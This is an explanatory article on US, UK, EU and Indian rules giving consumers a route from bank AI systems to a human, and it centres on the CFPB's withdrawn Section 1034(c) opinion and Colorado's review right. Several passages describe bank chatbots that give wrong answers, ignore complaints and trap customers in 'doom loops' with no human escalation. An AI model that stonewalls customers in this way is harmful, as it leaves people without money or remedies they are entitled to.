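# The right to reach a human when AI handles consumer finance: rules in the US, UK, EU and India

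## What does it mean to have a right to reach a human?

Banks and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers' questions, decide on credit and handle complaints. A right to reach a human is a legal entitlement to get from such a system to a person. In consumer finance the phrase can mean several things, since the person who answers the phone may have no power over the decision the customer is calling about. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India all have rules on the subject, but in each the rules are spread across more than one place.

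Lawyers and commentators often cite four instruments together: an advisory opinion on Section 1034(c) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Act, the UK's Consumer Duty, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and an Indian ombudsman scheme. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency for consumer finance, issued the advisory opinion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, supervises its banks and many of its other lenders. Data protection authorities in every EU member state and the UK enforce personal data law, which applies to lenders because credit decisions use applicants' personal data.

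### Where AI meets the customer

Most customers first encounter a bank's AI when they ask it a question. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026, and 74% reported at least piloting AI in customer support. The share was 82% among fintechs (younger, technology-led financial companies) and 67% among traditional institutions. These figures probably overstate how often customers encounter AI, because firms volunteered for the survey and reported on themselves, small firms made up much of the sample, and a pilot counted the same as a full launch.

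In the same survey, 54% of firms were piloting or using AI for credit risk and underwriting, the work of judging whether an applicant is likely to repay and on what terms to lend. A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India to study AI in finance also named credit approvals among the high-stakes tasks that AI is moving into. The 54% could include both lenders whose underwriters weigh a model's score with the rest of the file and lenders that reject applications based on the score without anyone looking at them.

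Automated refusals also predate the current wave of AI. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the FCA's board, notes that rules-based systems and narrow statistical models have long supported credit scoring. Adding AI to a loan assessment that was already automated does not change the human role. An applicant may therefore be refused automatically by a system that uses no modern AI, and have just as much trouble finding someone to talk to about it.

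The use of AI in complaints handling is harder to measure because it is not among the Cambridge survey's 28 categories of AI use, which range from software development to climate risk. The Data Lab's *AI-led Business Transformation*, a webinar by NatWest's head of AI and data science innovation, describes a large retail complaints operation that uses AI tools to communicate with customers, summarise cases and support decisions. Mills expects AI systems increasingly to support complaints handling or carry it out, with people more likely to stay involved in complex investigations and disputed transactions. This forecast of what firms will choose to do places no duty on them.

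The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This is weak evidence that AI causes few problems, because a customer who does not know that AI played a part will complain only about the refused loan or the blocked card. The RBI's committee recommended that firms tell customers when they are dealing with AI, which would at least make AI-related complaints easier to recognise.

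### Chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot, in the narrow sense, produces text but does not change the customer's account. Older chatbots follow a script and match the customer's words to a limited set of answers, while newer ones can interpret a freely worded question and use product information to reply.

An AI agent takes actions as well as producing text. It might update a customer's record, move money or close a complaint. Mills warns that firms use "agent" loosely, sometimes for old rules-based workflows with little autonomy, and reserves the word for systems that choose how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot needs the right one, but if an agent closes their complaint or sends their payment to the wrong place, they need a person with the power to reopen the complaint or trace the money.

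UK firms have adopted agents quickly but have given them little freedom. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's joint survey with the FCA. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents. The agents' most common job is to support decisions that people make. Some 46% of firms had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain steps. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy to start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

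Agent use is lower still in work that directly affects customers. According to DIGIT, 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including plans for the coming year. For sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, the share was at most 9%, including plans. The Cambridge centre's 74% is consistent with the 16% because it covers any AI in customer support and includes pilots. Together, the two surveys suggest that a customer stuck with a machine today is more likely to be dealing with a chatbot or a scoring model than an agent acting on its own.

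Mills grades AI systems by what they leave the human to do. At the lowest level, the human is an operator who uses AI as a tool, such as a call-centre worker seeing suggested replies during a live call. A collaborator works through the task with the system. A consultant gives guidance while the AI leads by comparing options and recommending one. An approver authorises the main steps of what the AI has prepared, and an observer watches the results while the AI acts within limits set in advance. At this last level, the AI might resolve a customer's service request from start to finish, with staff checking quality and complaints afterwards.

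This scale is useful for a firm's risk managers, but it doesn't measure whether customers can reach a human. The human it describes may be an employee the customer never meets. A bank could have staff approve every action its AI proposes and still publish no phone number. Another could run a generous helpline whose workers have no say over what the AI does.

### Access, review and outside adjudication

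Human escalation means moving a consumer's question, decision or complaint from an automated system to a person. Laws differ in what they require once the consumer reaches that person, and most confusion about the right to reach a human comes from treating three separate duties as one.

*Access to a person* means the firm must let the consumer talk or write to a human, whether or not that human can change anything. *Review by a person* means the firm must have a human with authority reconsider a decision or a complaint. *Outside adjudication* means a body independent of the firm, such as an ombudsman, decides the dispute.

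Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and the applicant rings the helpline. A call-centre worker answers promptly and politely, finds the application and confirms the refusal. But the worker cannot see how the model reached its score and has no authority to send the case to an underwriter. The bank would have complied with a law that required only access to a human, though the applicant is no closer to a different decision.

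A customer can also get a review without speaking to anyone. Suppose a bank refuses an application, and the applicant fills in an online form asking it to look again. An underwriter checks the file, decides that the refusal was correct and sends a standard letter. Someone with authority has reconsidered the decision, but the applicant had no chance to explain the item on the credit file that led to the refusal. Some laws add a right to be heard to the right of review. Where the law does not, the firm decides how much the customer gets to say.

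Giving a reviewer formal authority does not guarantee a real second look either. Mills cautions that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too many cases, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. For example, a reviewer who has ninety seconds per file and sees only the score will tend to agree with it.

Unlike the other two duties, outside adjudication brings in someone with no stake in the firm's decision. But it usually comes late, because ombudsmen generally expect the customer to complain to the firm first and give it time to answer. That delay matters far more to someone who cannot pay the rent than to someone disputing an old fee. Ombudsmen also have limited powers. One may be able to order compensation for bad service but not to tell a bank whom to lend to.

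An ombudsman also depends on the firm's own records, and automated systems make those records less certain. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service wants the FCA to set clear expectations for firms to explain how AI contributed to an outcome. It has also asked for clarity on record keeping, on how consumers can reach a human, and on disputes in which no human took part, such as when a consumer's own AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot. If such an exchange goes wrong, there may be nobody on either side who can say what the parties agreed.

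### A refused loan and a frozen account

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan through a large bank's app. The bank's system calculates a score from her credit file and current account data, and refuses her within seconds because the score is below the cut-off. No employee has seen the application. She sees a message that she does not meet the bank's lending criteria. She suspects that a debt she cleared two years ago still appears as unpaid on her credit file, and she wants someone at the bank to look at the proof and decide again. When she rings the helpline, a worker confirms the refusal but cannot change it.

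Suppose a man banks with another large institution that has no branch near him. On a Friday evening, its fraud-monitoring system freezes his account after an unusual payment. His wages are in the account and his rent is due on Monday. He does not know whether the bank thinks he is committing fraud or is the victim of it. The app offers him a chatbot, which tells him the account is under review and he doesn't need to do anything. He asks for a person and gets the same message. He types that he wants to make a complaint, and the chatbot thanks him for his patience. The phone number on the back of his card leads to a recorded message that sends him back to the app.

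The woman has already reached a human but needs one with the authority to decide her case. The man also needs someone with authority, in his case to lift the freeze, but he hasn't yet been able to put his case to anyone. His case is also much more urgent. The bank's decision to freeze his account is temporary, with no stated end, and it is unclear whether a law that grants review of "decisions" would cover it.

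### How binding is the rule?

How much a customer can insist on also depends on the kind of legal text that contains the promise. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts apply it, and a firm cannot opt out. An EU regulation has much the same effect because it applies directly in every member state, without needing a national law. The GDPR, which contains Article 22, is an EU regulation.

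Statutes often give a regulator the power to make binding rules. The FCA made the Consumer Duty under such a power, and a firm that breaches it risks a fine or an order to compensate its customers. The RBI's ombudsman scheme, which a new version replaced from 1 July 2026, also rests on statutory powers. In many cases only the regulator can enforce a binding rule, so the customer has no claim in court. In those cases, the customer's "right" is shorthand for a duty on the firm that benefits the customer.

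Binding and non-binding text can appear in the same document. The FCA's Handbook, for instance, marks each provision with a letter, R for a rule and G for guidance, and a reader who overlooks the letter may mistake guidance for an obligation.

Drafts and the recommendations of reviews or committees are not binding. The FCA's board and executive will decide which of the Mills Review's recommendations to take forward, and the RBI or others must act on its committee's 26 recommendations before any lender has to follow them. Firms may sensibly prepare for such proposals, but a customer with a frozen account cannot rely on them to reach a human.

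Guidance falls in between. It explains how a regulator interprets existing law, and firms tend to follow it because the same regulator decides whom to investigate. But a court may interpret the law differently, and the regulator can withdraw its guidance without the legislature's approval. The CFPB withdrew its advisory opinion on Section 1034(c) in May 2025, for example, but the statute itself did not change.

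## Did the CFPB's Section 1034(c) opinion require banks to offer a human?

The opinion did not require banks to offer a human. The CFPB read Section 1034(c) as requiring large banks to answer customers' questions about their own accounts promptly, accurately and without unreasonable obstacles, but it let them choose how. A bank could use a chatbot if the chatbot met that standard. The opinion covered only requests for information, so even while it was in force, it did not entitle anyone refused a loan to a second decision.

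### What the statute requires

Congress passed Section 1034 in 2010 as part of its response to the financial crisis, and it took effect on 21 July 2011. When it announced the 2023 opinion, the CFPB traced the provision to the period before and during the crisis, when many struggling homeowners could not find out which company held their mortgage. The first two subsections deal with complaints that consumers send to the CFPB, while subsection (c) lets customers go directly to the bank.

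The U.S. Code's *Response to consumer complaints and inquiries* requires a covered institution to comply "in a timely manner" with "a consumer request for information" about a financial product that the consumer obtained from it. The information must concern the consumer's account and be in the institution's control or possession, and it includes supporting documents. The requirement does not mention a person, a phone line or a fee, and it sets no deadline in days.

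Section 1034(c) applies to banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in total assets, and to their affiliates. It doesn't cover small community banks, however automated their service, or online lenders with no large bank in their corporate group.

Congress exempted four kinds of information from the duty. A bank can withhold confidential commercial information, such as the algorithms behind credit scores and other risk scores. It can also withhold information it collected to prevent fraud or money laundering, or to detect other unlawful conduct. It does not have to disclose anything that another law requires it to keep confidential. The last exception covers "any nonpublic or confidential information", including confidential material that passes between banks and their supervisors. Read literally, that exception would eliminate the duty, since a customer's balance is also nonpublic.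 The CFPB listed the exception in its 2023 opinion without explaining its limits.

These limits leave little for the woman whose loan application a bank's system refused. The statute probably doesn't cover a question about the refusal, because she never obtained the loan, and even if it did, the bank could withhold its scoring algorithm. The man with the frozen account is better placed, because he can ask for his balance, his recent transactions and the terms of the account. But the bank can withhold whatever its fraud monitoring collected, which may well include the reason for the freeze, and a right to information doesn't oblige it to release his wages.

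### What the CFPB added in 2023

For twelve years the CFPB published no guidance on Section 1034(c). In 2022 it asked the public about customer service at large banks. Legal Services NYC, a legal aid group, described low-income customers who had trouble getting documents about restraints on their accounts. Tzedek DC, another legal aid group, described disabled clients who could not see what a large bank had relied on to close their fraud disputes.

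The CFPB announced its opinion on 11 October 2023. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB eyes account access, statement fees in new guidance* (2023), the announcement was part of a wider Biden administration push on consumer fees, and fees take up much of the opinion. In *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions*, the agency interpreted information "concerning" an account broadly, to cover balances, interest rates, transactions, recurring payments and the schedule of fees. Customers could also request documents such as old statements, images of cheques or the agreement they signed, and they did not have to cite the statute.

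In the CFPB's reading, a bank "controls" information if it has the right or the practical ability to get it from someone else. That would include records held by an outside company that runs the bank's chatbot. A customer could therefore ask for the chatbot's records about their account. They probably could not ask for the bank's policy on when the chatbot should hand a conversation to an employee, because a bank's internal operating procedures do not concern any particular customer's account.

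The opinion's central test was whether a bank had imposed conditions that "unreasonably impeded" customers' ability to request and receive information. Banks could still require reasonable identity checks and data security measures. Fees generally failed the test, whatever the bank called them, because some customers cannot afford even a small charge and others will decide that asking is not worth the money. The CFPB said, for example, that a bank would likely break the law by charging customers to state a balance, give a loan payoff figure, supply a copy of a cheque or spend staff time on an inquiry. It accepted that a bank could charge someone who kept asking for a document it had already supplied.

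The CFPB then applied the test to obstacles other than fees. A bank might violate Section 1034(c), depending on the circumstances, if it:

- kept customers waiting excessively long to put a request to a representative;
- made them submit the same request several times;
- required them to deal with a chatbot that did not understand them or respond adequately;
- sent them to a third party for information it already had.

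The chatbot example drew on a report on chatbots in consumer finance that the CFPB had published that June.

The CFPB set no fixed time limit for responses. A bank would generally have to produce readily available information faster than old or scattered records. If another federal rule set a deadline for the same request, meeting that deadline would usually be enough.

The answer also had to be complete and correct. If a customer asked for every payment to a particular shop since the account opened, and the bank held seven years of records, sending only one year's worth would be a violation. So would quoting the wrong monthly fee. The CFPB applied the same standard to automated systems, so a bank could break the law by using technology that failed to recognise a request or gave an inaccurate or incomplete reply. Under this reading, the bank was responsible for a chatbot's mistakes about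 a customer's account even if no employee was involved.

### Why this was not a right to a person

In the opinion's summary, the CFPB wrote that banks could respond through "any means or channels they choose" and noted that the statute does not require an answer in any specific form, whether written, spoken or electronic. A chatbot that understands the question, checks the account and gives the right figure within seconds would satisfy every part of the opinion, so the customer would have no grounds to insist on hearing it from an employee.

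The passage on waiting times is the closest the CFPB came to requiring access to a person. It describes waits to make a request to a customer service representative, so it protected customers of banks that relied on human staff and employed too few of them. If a bank closed its phone line and answered every account question properly through its app, its customers would have no such wait and the passage would not apply.

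Even so, the opinion gave banks a practical reason to keep some people available. Chatbots still get some questions wrong, and a bank that offered no other route would have risked violating Section 1034(c) each time. Handing the customer to an employee was the obvious remedy, though a bank could equally have used a secure message form or a better chatbot. Under the opinion, the employee needed only enough access to find the information, not the authority to reverse a refusal, refund a payment or reopen a complaint.

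### The withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In the withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025, 90 FR 20084), acting director Russell Vought gave three reasons, each meant to be sufficient on its own.

Vought's first reason was that the CFPB should issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance on firms. He preferred to withdraw everything on the list while the agency reviewed it. His second was that the agency was cutting its enforcement to what statutes required, partly because other federal and state regulators did much of the same work, so it had no pressing need for documents to guide enforcement. Finally, he argued that nobody had a strong claim to rely on the documents, because firms and consumers knew that guidance was generally non-binding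 and any part that went further than the statute was unlawful.

None of these reasons depends on the 1034(c) opinion being wrong. Vought wrote that the policy applied even to guidance that might "advance a permissible interpretation" of the law. But in a footnote he cited the opinion as an example of guidance at odds with its statute, because the CFPB had found a likely ban on fees in a provision that is "silent as to fees". The footnote does not discuss chatbots, waiting times or accuracy.

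Industry and consumer groups did not divide neatly in their reactions to the mass withdrawal. The trade body America's Credit Unions said in *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more* that it generally preferred formal rulemaking, in which the public can comment first, but acknowledged that some of the withdrawn guidance had given credit unions clarity and flexibility. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a non-profit that works for low-income consumers, responded differently, publishing a paper the day after the withdrawal on the "continued vitality" of the 67 documents. Its library entry for the opinion, *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (2023), refers readers to that paper.

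### Was the CFPB's reading right?

The dispute over fees is about the meaning of "comply". In 2023 the CFPB argued that "shall comply" obliges a bank to do what the customer asks, so a bank that refuses until the customer meets an unreasonable condition has not complied. Nothing in the text permits such conditions, and the agency added that banks could nullify the right if they were free to impose them.

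Vought's objection has some merit. A bank that charges five dollars for a copy of a cheque and sends it the same afternoon has complied with the request in the ordinary sense of the word. Congress also explicitly gave consumers free annual copies of their credit reports in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but wrote nothing similar into Section 1034(c). And if the CFPB wanted to ban a whole class of fees, it could have proposed a regulation and taken comments.

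The statute does not mention fees, but that does not settle whether banks may charge them, because it also does not mention identity checks, which both sides would presumably allow. Any workable reading has to accept some conditions and reject others. Few people would say that a bank demanding $500 to disclose a balance had complied. The CFPB rejected conditions that "unreasonably impede" a request. That phrase is not in the statute, and a court might set a different limit, for example by letting a bank recover the cost of copying.

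The CFPB had a stronger case on accuracy. A customer who asks what the monthly fee is and gets the wrong figure has not received the information requested. Nor has a customer whose request the chatbot never recognises. Neither conclusion depends on the opinion's reasoning about fees, so a court could reject that reasoning and still find that a bank whose chatbot failed in either of these ways had broken the law.

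It is less clear whether long hold times breach the duty to respond in a timely manner, because the duty applies to a "request" and a customer who is still on hold has arguably not made one. But on that reading, a bank could avoid the duty by never answering the phone. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

### Fifteen years without a case

The CFPB said it had never made a supervisory finding or brought an enforcement action under Section 1034(c) before October 2023. It then said it did not intend to seek money from banks for violations that occurred before 1 February 2024. It also asked some institutions about their fees.

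The results appeared in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2024), a periodic summary of what its examiners find. Some of the institutions had stopped charging for printed statements, copies of cheques, account research or balance inquiries at other companies' cash machines. The agency estimated that customers would save millions of dollars a year. It described only changes to charges, reported no violation of Section 1034(c), and did not name the institutions or say how many had changed their fees. Examiners also found institutions blocking calls from customers with frozen accounts, but they treated this as an unfair practice under a different part of the Act.

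The CFPB made a similar choice in its most prominent case about unreachable staff. In December 2024 it sued Comerica Bank, which ran Direct Express, a prepaid card programme that paid federal benefits to about 4.5 million people. The complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Comerica Bank* (2024), alleged that one of the bank's contractors had deliberately disconnected almost 25 million calls in a little over four years, 3.5 million more than it answered. Callers who stayed connected in the spring of 2022 waited over an hour on average. One woman could not access her benefits for three months because the system kept dropping her calls.

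The CFPB had listed excessive waits as a possible violation in 2023, but none of the complaint's thirteen counts relied on Section 1034(c). The likely reason is that many of these callers needed more than information, such as a replacement card, a stopped payment or a theft investigation, and the agency could address those failures more directly through the ban on unfair practices and the law on electronic payments. The CFPB's case page, *Comerica Bank*, records that the agency dropped the suit on 11 April 2025 but kept the right to refile it. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

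### Who can enforce it now?

Large banks still have a statutory duty to answer requests for account information in a timely manner, but a customer whose bank ignores a request almost certainly cannot sue under Section 1034(c). The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware has held that the Consumer Financial Protection Act does not give individuals a right to sue, and noted in another case that "numerous courts" had reached the same conclusion. These rulings concern the Act in general, and there appears to be no separate decision on Section 1034(c). A customer could point out that this provision specifically covers requests made by consumers, but would be arguing against a settled line of cases.

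Enforcement therefore falls to public authorities. In the withdrawal notice, the CFPB pointed to state attorneys general and the other federal agencies that supervise banks. Both have less power here than the notice implies. Section 1042 of the Act, printed in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Title X* (2011), bars state attorneys general from suing a national bank (one with a federal charter) to enforce the Act's own provisions. They can sue a national bank only to enforce a regulation the CFPB has issued under the Act, and the CFPB has issued none under Section 1034(c). The main consumer banks of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are all national banks. State enforcement is a more realistic threat to large state-chartered banks.

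For institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, Section 1025 of the Act gives the CFPB, rather than federal bank supervisors such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, primary responsibility for examining compliance with consumer law and enforcing it. Another supervisor can recommend that the CFPB take action, and can bring its own case if the CFPB has not done so within 120 days. An examiner who noticed a bank's chatbot giving customers false balances could start that process, though the examiner's agency may not pursue it if it has other priorities.

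Even without the opinion, the CFPB can still sue a firm that violates federal consumer financial law. Under the U.S. Code's *Litigation authority*, it can seek penalties or an injunction, generally within three years of discovering the violation. A future director could therefore bring a case over something a bank is doing today. The current leadership has shown little interest in doing so. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, the agency has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025.

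The CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it does not appear to have reissued or replaced the opinion. On 2 April 2026, the law firm's tracker still listed it as withdrawn. Cooley's *CFPB Rescinds Advisory Opinion on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026) reports that in June the agency rescinded another advisory opinion, on lending programmes designed to meet special social needs.

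## What else in US law gets a consumer to a person?

Among the main federal rules on consumer credit and payments, only two require a firm to provide a human. Nationwide credit bureaus, which compile the reports lenders rely on, must staff a phone line. Most mortgage servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments, must put borrowers who fall behind in touch with their staff. The other rules set deadlines and standards for the firm's answer, and firms could lawfully use software to meet most of them. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give people a broader right to ask for a human to reconsider an automated refusal.

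| Federal duty | Main deadline | Does the rule require a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of refused credit (Regulation B) | 30 days from a completed application | No |
| Credit report dispute (Fair Credit Reporting Act) | 30 days, or 45 in some cases | Not to investigate, but nationwide bureaus must staff a phone line |
| Payment error (Regulation E) | 10 business days, or usually 45 days if the bank credits the money in the meantime | No |
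| Missed mortgage payment (Regulation X) | Live contact by day 36, assigned staff by day 45 | Yes |
| Appeal against a refused loan modification (Regulation X) | 30 days from the appeal | Yes, and not the staff who first evaluated the application |

### Refused credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice. The notice must either give the main reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. In the second case, the notice must include the name, address and phone number of a "person or office" that will supply the reasons. Because the contact can be an office, an automated phone line that sent out the right reasons would probably comply.

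The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The woman whose bank told her only that she did not meet its lending criteria has therefore not yet received a valid reason, and she can insist on one.

The CFPB applied this rule to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 said that a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give reasons. Circular 2023-03 said that a lender could not tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if that was not the real one. Neither gave applicants a right to talk to a person. The agency withdrew both in May 2025, along with the Section 1034(c) opinion, but Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons.

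If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau that supplied the report and explain the applicant's right to a free copy. The woman could then check whether her old debt still appears as unpaid and dispute the entry. The bureau must consider the proof she sends, pass the dispute to the company that reported the debt, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. The Act requires a reasonable investigation but does not require a person to carry it out, so software that compared her receipt with the creditor's records might meet that standard. Courts have faulted bureaus that did little more than repeat what the creditor told them, and doing the same with software would not make the investigation reasonable.

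Separately, when a nationwide bureau sends consumers their files, it must include a toll-free number at which "personnel are accessible" during normal business hours. It is hard to read "personnel" as including a chatbot. Even so, Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023) describes someone who spent two weeks trying to reach a person at Experian, one of the three nationwide bureaus. A mortgage lender could not obtain the consumer's credit report, although Experian's website and chatbot both showed it as unfrozen. Experian resolved the problem after the consumer complained to the CFPB.

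If the dispute succeeds, the woman can ask the bureau to send the corrected report to the bank, but no federal rule requires the bank to reconsider her application. She would have to reapply, and the same system might assess her.

### Disputed payments

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumer accounts, including debit card purchases and transfers. A customer can report an unauthorised or incorrect payment by phone or in writing, normally within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. The bank must investigate, and it must correct any error within one business day of finding it. If it finds none, it must explain why in writing and offer the documents it relied on.

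A bank could have software do all of this, from taking the report and comparing the payment with the bank's records to crediting the account and sending the letter. The bank would still be liable for a poor investigation, and in some cases a court can triple the customer's damages if the bank did not investigate in good faith.

A chatbot might also fail to recognise that the customer is reporting an error. A bank can require customers to use a particular phone number or address for these reports, but only if it has reasonable procedures for directing them there. So a customer who types "I didn't make this payment" should at least get the number, though an automated voice may answer the call.

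These rules do little for the man with the frozen account. Regulation E's definition of an error covers problems with particular payments, such as a wrong amount or an unauthorised transfer, but not a bank's decision to block the whole account.

### Missed mortgage payments

Regulation X requires more human contact than the other rules because many borrowers could not get help from their servicers during the foreclosure crisis. A servicer must try to make live contact with a borrower by the 36th day after a missed payment. Under the official commentary, a phone call or a meeting counts, but a recorded message does not. By day 45 the servicer should have assigned staff whom the borrower can reach by phone. If the staff do not answer, the servicer must be able to provide a live response "in a timely manner". The staff must be able to explain the options for avoiding foreclosure and the status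 of the borrower's application.

The CFPB wrote these rules in 2013, before AI could hold a convincing phone conversation. A servicer might now argue that a call from an AI voice agent is live contact, and the commentary does not settle this. The servicer would have more trouble arguing that the agent is "personnel". But the rule on assigning staff requires suitable policies and procedures, so one unanswered call would not necessarily break it.

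Regulation X also gives some borrowers a review by a person. If a servicer refuses to modify a loan, a borrower who applied at least 90 days before a foreclosure sale can appeal within 14 days. Staff who did not evaluate the application must then review the appeal. People refused a new mortgage have no such appeal, and neither do most customers of small servicers, which have 5,000 or fewer mortgages and service only their own loans.

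Any borrower can also write to a servicer about an error on their account. The servicer generally has five business days to acknowledge the letter and 30 to correct the error or explain why it found none, but it could use software for both steps.

### The CFPB's plan for a single button

The CFPB considered a more general right to reach a person after studying chatbots in 2023. Its report *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published that June, examined how banks were using chatbots in place of staff. All ten of the largest commercial banks had one, according to Goodwin's *CFPB Highlights Risks Arising From Chatbot Usage in Banking Industry* (2023), and an estimated 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. A National Law Review article puts the number of users at 98 million, which is closer to 37% of adults than of the whole population.

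The agency warned that chatbots could give wrong information, fail to notice when customers invoked their legal rights, and trap them in "doom loops" of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person. Consumer Finance Monitor's *New CFPB report highlights concerns with growing use of chatbots* (2023) notes that the CFPB expected the loss of human support to hurt some groups more, including people with limited English or technical ability. Much of the evidence came from complaints, which can show how chatbots fail but not how often. The report created no new duties, but the CFPB (2023) reminded firms that chatbots must comply with the same consumer laws as the processes they replace.

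In August 2024 the Biden White House announced that the CFPB would begin work on a rule requiring companies under its jurisdiction to let customers reach a human by pressing a single button. The fact sheet, which The American Presidency Project reproduces, presented the rule as a remedy for long phone menus. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that other agencies would take similar measures for the businesses they regulate. The button would have connected customers to a person, but the announcement did not require that person to have any authority over the customer's problem.

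The CFPB does not appear to have published a proposed rule before the administration left office five months later. Its current leadership wants to reduce the burden on firms and is unlikely to revive the plan.

### Enforcing the federal duties

Consumers can sue over many of these duties themselves, so they depend less on the CFPB than they do under Section 1034(c). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (which Regulation E implements), the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rules on credit bureau investigations, and Regulation X's rule on appeals all allow private suits. A consumer who wins can usually recover legal fees as well as damages.

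A regulator is still better placed to spot a chatbot that has missed thousands of error reports, since each customer sees only their own case. The CFPB now has less capacity for that work. In April 2025 its leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, and the resulting court case was still unresolved at the start of 2026. In July 2025 Congress cut the agency's maximum funding from 12% to 6.5% of a baseline tied to the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

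The agency also told staff in April 2025 to halve the number of examinations. Its stated first priority for the remaining work was mortgages, where federal law most clearly requires human contact. The next was the accuracy of the data that companies send to credit bureaus.

### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law covers "automated decision-making technology", which includes simple scoring systems as well as modern AI, and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a firm 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. A lender can include this information in its federal adverse action notice. The consumer can then ask how to correct inaccurate data and request "meaningful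 human review".

The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. They must not simply default to that output. If the woman lived in Colorado, someone at the bank should look at the proof that she cleared her debt, and that person could approve the loan or refuse her again. The statute does not give her a right to speak to the reviewer.

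The right can apply even if an employee took part in the original decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that it is enough for the technology to guide or assist a decision, provided its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Firms and regulators may disagree about whether an output meets those conditions. Under an October 2026 draft of the state's rules, officials would presume that a system influenced the result if an employee reviewed its output and made a decision consistent with it. A firm could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the employee had independently reviewed substantial information.

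Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that a trained employee may agree with an accurate system for independent reasons, so agreement does not prove that the system influenced the employee. That is true, but the customer cannot know how the employee reached the decision. The firm can record what the employee looked at, so it makes sense to ask the firm for proof.

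Firms must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a bigger limit on the right. A lender could argue that reconsidering thousands of refusals for very small loans would cost more than the loans are worth. According to a legal update by the law firm Seyfarth, the draft rules of August 2026 set out factors for judging what is reasonable and, for some adverse outcomes, a presumption in favour of review. Where feasible, the reviewer would also have to be independent of the original decision-maker and able to work without the automated system.

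The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, wrote that firms could not responsibly build a review operation "in a matter of weeks" and asked for nine to twelve months. The October draft kept the January date, but Crenshaw reports that the state promised in a cover letter to focus its enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

Colorado has since adopted its rules, and PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover both activities. The right can therefore matter long after a lender has approved a loan. In its August draft, the Colorado Department of Law (2026) gave the example of a bank whose system decides to send an overdue credit card debt to collections.

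Colorado's new AI law has no general exemption for banks. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* explains that the 2024 law would have let them rely on equivalent federal or state supervision, but the new law does not. The new law does exclude activities relating to technology used for fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, so the man whose account a fraud-monitoring system froze would probably have no right to a review. Neither would a customer stuck with a chatbot that has made no decision about them.

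Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the firm normally gets 60 days to do so before facing a lawsuit. This grace period does not cover knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030. A consumer whose bank ignores a request for review can complain to the attorney general but has no new right to sue.

### California's exemption for financial data

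California's rules on automated decisions also take full effect on 1 January 2027. A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, including one about lending, must let consumers either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Unlike Colorado's law, the rules apply only where the technology replaces human decision-making. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they don't cover a business if an employee understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

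Few people who apply for consumer loans will benefit from these rules. The rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That information generally includes what people give a bank when they apply for a personal loan, and the bank's records of their accounts. The California act also exempts much of the use of credit reports.

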